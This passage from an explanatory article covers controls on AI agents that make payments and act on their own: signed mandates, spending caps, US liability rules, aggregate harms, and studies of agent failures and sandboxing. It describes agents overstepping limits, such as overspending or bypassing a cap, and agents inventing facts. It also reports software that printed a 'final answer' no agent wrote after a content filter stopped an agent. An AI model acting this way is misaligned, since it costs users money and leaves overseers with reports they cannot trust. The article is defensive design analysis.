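| Spending cap | The final total and $60 | A $58 helmet with $6 delivery |
| Permitted merchant | The shop's verified identity and the two she named | A website that imitates one of the shops |
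| Expiry | The time of the purchase and Friday at 6 p.m. | An offer that the agent accepts on Saturday |

The wallet provider, the payment processor or the shop may run these comparisons, depending on the set-up. A signed mandate makes them possible but doesn't ensure that anyone runs them. The software should also record that the mandate has been used. Otherwise the agent could buy two helmets for $52 each, and both purchases would pass.

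Davidovic and Tourpe divide the process into three layers. In the first, the agent decides what to buy. In the second, fixed rules authorise the payment, and the third settles it. All the checks on the mandate belong in the second layer. The third carries out the instruction without checking it again, so an error that passes the second layer becomes a completed payment.

The software also has to check the agent's current mandate at the moment of purchase. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller had no reason to doubt the agent, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A final confirmation or a cooling-off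 period would have given the manager a chance to stop the deal.

### Where to enforce a spending cap

The agent's own software, the wallet or the card system can each enforce a cap:

| Enforced by | Payments it covers | What it can take into account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Those the agent makes through that software | The task, the item and the reason for buying it | The agent may be able to change the cap or pay another way |
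| The wallet | Everything that leaves the wallet | Amount, speed and recipient | Anyone who controls the wallet's settings can raise the cap |
| The card network or issuing bank | Everything charged to the card | Amount, merchant and spending pattern | It usually cannot tell what the agent bought |

Some cryptocurrency wallets are programs that can enforce such rules themselves. Davidovic and Tourpe mention the ERC-6900 standard, which supports spending limits, limits on speed, lists of permitted recipients and approval steps. A user can also limit losses without any special rule by putting only $100 in the wallet.

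A company other than the card network may be responsible for a spending cap associated with that network. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 briefing by the US law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match that instruction, and keep records. If such a company applies the cap in its own software and the software has a bug, a payment over the cap can reach Visa looking like an ordinary one.

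The caps therefore work well together. A user could set a $60 limit for the helmet in the agent's software and a $200 weekly limit in the wallet or on the card. The $60 limit fits the task closely, and the weekly limit still holds if the agent's software fails.

### The wrong thing for the right price

An agent can follow every term of its mandate and still make a bad purchase, because the software can only check what the user wrote down. A helmet might cost $52, come from a permitted shop and still be too small. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's stated requirements but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger would probably miss the connection. A person booking the flight would be more likely to notice the problem, even though the user never mentioned the length of the layover.

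More detailed forms prevent some of these mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe an employee who asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, and the agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form would have had empty boxes for departure airport and cabin class, and the agent would have had to ask.

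No form can list every condition, though, and longer forms make the agent less convenient. Goodwin recommends asking the user to confirm only unusual or riskier purchases. A refundable ticket also helps, because it limits the loss from conditions nobody thought of.

### Who bears the loss under US law

If an agent exceeds its instructions, the customer's position depends partly on how it paid. This table mostly follows Goodwin's reading of the law:

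| Payment | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised it if they gave the agent their credentials |
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent appeared to have authority, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
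| Business payment or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

If an agent with a $60 limit spends $600 by bank transfer, the customer probably cannot recover the money from the bank unless they had told the bank they were withdrawing the agent's authority, or the bank broke its own security procedures. If the agent paid by credit card, the customer may have grounds to dispute the purchase. The shop then usually bears the loss, even though the agent made the mistake.

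Goodwin considers the position between customers and their banks largely settled. But Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, consider it unresolved whether giving an AI agent access to an account satisfies Regulation E, and what happens under the regulation if the agent violates the consumer's instructions. Both are law firms' opinions rather than court decisions, so a consumer cannot count on getting the money back. Klungness and colleagues add that Regulation E does not protect payments made entirely in cryptocurrency.

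The customer may also have a claim against the company that provided the agent. US payment law does not settle such disputes, so they depend on the contract, general legal principles and the facts of the case. A signed mandate should help. If it authorized $60 and the agent spent $600, the customer has good evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. If the helmet is too small and the mandate doesn't mention size, the same record helps the company. According to Klungness and colleagues, AP2's mandates are still untested in court.

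Caps are especially useful under these rules because they limit losses before anyone has to argue about liability. A customer with only $100 in the wallet can lose no more than $100, whichever reading of Regulation E is correct.

### The IMF note's assessment

Davidovic and Tourpe, whose views are their own and not the IMF's, think agent payments are at an early stage. They do not object to using language models in payments, since banks have used forms of AI to detect fraud for decades. Their main concern is a system that behaves unpredictably and can make irreversible payments without proper controls, so they want fixed rules between the agent's decision and the movement of money.

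The law is one obstacle. Most payment rules assume that each payment can be traced to an instruction from the account holder, but a mandate may cover purchases that the user never reviewed individually. The paper argues that the law will need a broader concept of authorisation, based on mandates that others can verify and audit.

They also expect the risk to shift from errors in single payments to the behaviour of the whole system. For example, many agents might react to the same news in the same way. Separating the three layers does not prevent this, since each payment could be properly authorised. The three-layer model is a proposal for how payments should work, and the note does not test whether it reduces losses.

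### Many permitted actions can add up to harm

Reid and colleagues write that some harm has no decisive step because it comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Suppose 50 agents share 10,000 credits a day for an online service, and each may use up to 500. If each needs 300, all of them are within their limits, but together they need 15,000. If they use credits at an even pace from midnight, the credits run out at 4 p.m. and every agent has to stop.

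Lowering each agent's cap to 200 would guarantee that the credits last, but if only 20 agents are busy that day, they can use just 4,000 credits and the other 6,000 go unused. The company would do better to monitor the shared total and slow all the agents as the credits run low, while keeping individual caps so that one faulty agent cannot use everything.

Markets can have a similar problem. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest electricity supplier within minutes. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next one. Each agent is acting within its user's instructions. Reid and colleagues suggest delays before such transactions take effect, and automatic pauses when a platform detects too many agents doing the same thing.

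Who can impose these limits depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can set a shared cap itself. If several companies use one marketplace, they need common rules, and the marketplace can enforce a limit on the total. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents, so each company can mainly limit its own agents and treat others as untrustworthy. This division is the most useful part of the framework because it shows where a company's own limits are no longer enough. The framework does not measure how well any of its controls work.

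### What developers use

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team that builds AI agents. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They listed its possible causes and the controls that prevent them, then its consequences and the controls that limit those. This is nearly the same division as between a preventive check and a downstream limit. The table shows how many developers discussed each kind of control:

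| Control | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, actions or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on the agent's actions or results | 14 |
| Filters on data going in or out | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Approval or correction by a user | 7 |
| Time-outs when a task takes too long or costs too much | 3 |

Surprisingly few developers mentioned time-outs, which are usually among the simplest limits to build. Many of the checks and filters themselves used language models, and 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. One said that such a check introduces "another point of failure". Some teams wrote their access rules as instructions to the agent, and one developer complained that such constraints "are not really constraints".

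Limits also made the products less useful. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work involved. One team replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow because the agent's results were hard to reproduce.

These numbers reflect what developers talked about, not how well the controls worked. All the developers worked for one company and had experience reducing agents' risks, so other teams may well do less. Ten said they lacked good ways to assess risks, which makes it hard for them to tell whether a control has helped.

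### Which controls might have caught the failures

Wang and colleagues studied records of failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote software. Claude, working from written rules, read each record in full and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. It then listed every type of control that could have both detected that error and reached the affected part of the system.

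The errors usually came early. In the larger collection, the first one typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure was visible. Of all 95 failures, 42% began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and 26% with something an agent had made up. The table shows how often Claude judged that a control could have caught the error:

| Control | Share of the 95 failed runs |
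|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A precise definition of the task and its limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual system | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when the agent makes no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Restoring a saved state | 1% |

The last figure is low because saving a copy does not detect errors, even in the 35 runs where restoring that copy would have been enough.

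In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The 74% for an independent judge is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because it measures only whether the evidence was available to a judge, not whether a real judge would have understood it. A judge built on a similar model might share the agent's mistake. The researchers did not rerun any task with a control in place. They compared Claude's findings with human labels for 88 runs, and the two placed the error within one step of each other in 59% of them, although the labels answer a slightly different question.

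The study also contains little about sandboxes, credentials or spending caps. In 92 of the runs, no agent changed anything outside its own test environment, so there was no outside damage to limit. The study's results mostly concern checks that help an agent get the right answer.

It did find one safeguard that failed badly. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the company providing the model stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of those failures. Software that stops an agent should report the stop, because people may otherwise mistake the result for finished work.

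### Usefulness and autonomy

Huang and Zhou recommend the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. Finding it takes some trial and error, because a restriction that is harmless for one task can make another impossible. One of the IBM developers said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

However, a limit can let people give an agent more freedom. Suppose a team gives its agent 200 tasks a week, each task produces ten permission requests, and each request takes 15 seconds to read. The team spends about 8 hours and 20 minutes a week on approvals. If a sandbox removes 84% of the requests, as in Anthropic's internal use, this falls to 1 hour and 20 minutes. If the sandbox also blocks 5% of the tasks, and a person needs ten minutes to sort out each one, that adds 1 hour and 40 minutes, so the team still saves more than five hours. The team would lose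 time if the sandbox blocked more than about a fifth of the tasks.

Limits can also help a company decide whether to use an agent at all. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get beyond the trial stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot predict. The usual solution is to restrict the agent to a narrow procedure, which rules out much of what makes it useful. Hard limits are an alternative, because they let an assessor work out the worst result even without being able to list everything the agent might do. If a coding agent runs overnight with a copy of the code, no live credentials, no network access and a $50 budget, the most the company could lose is one night's work and $50.

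This argument is weaker when the useful action is also the dangerous one. An agent that answers customers' emails has to send messages, so a sandbox that blocks sending would stop it from doing its job. The company can cap the number of emails per hour and restrict what customer data the agent can read, but even one email may promise a refund that the company does not owe. It makes sense to have a person approve each message of that kind.
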